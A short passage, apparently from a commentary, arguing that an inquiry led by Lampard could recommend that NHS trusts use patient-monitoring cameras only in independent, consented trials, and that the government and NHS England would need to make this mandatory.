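Research could continue during a suspension if Lampard recommended that trusts use the cameras only in an independent trial, with patients who agree to take part. Trusts could then no longer film patients for years without learning whether it helps them. An inquiry can't force trusts to comply, so the government and NHS England would have to make her recommendations mandatory.
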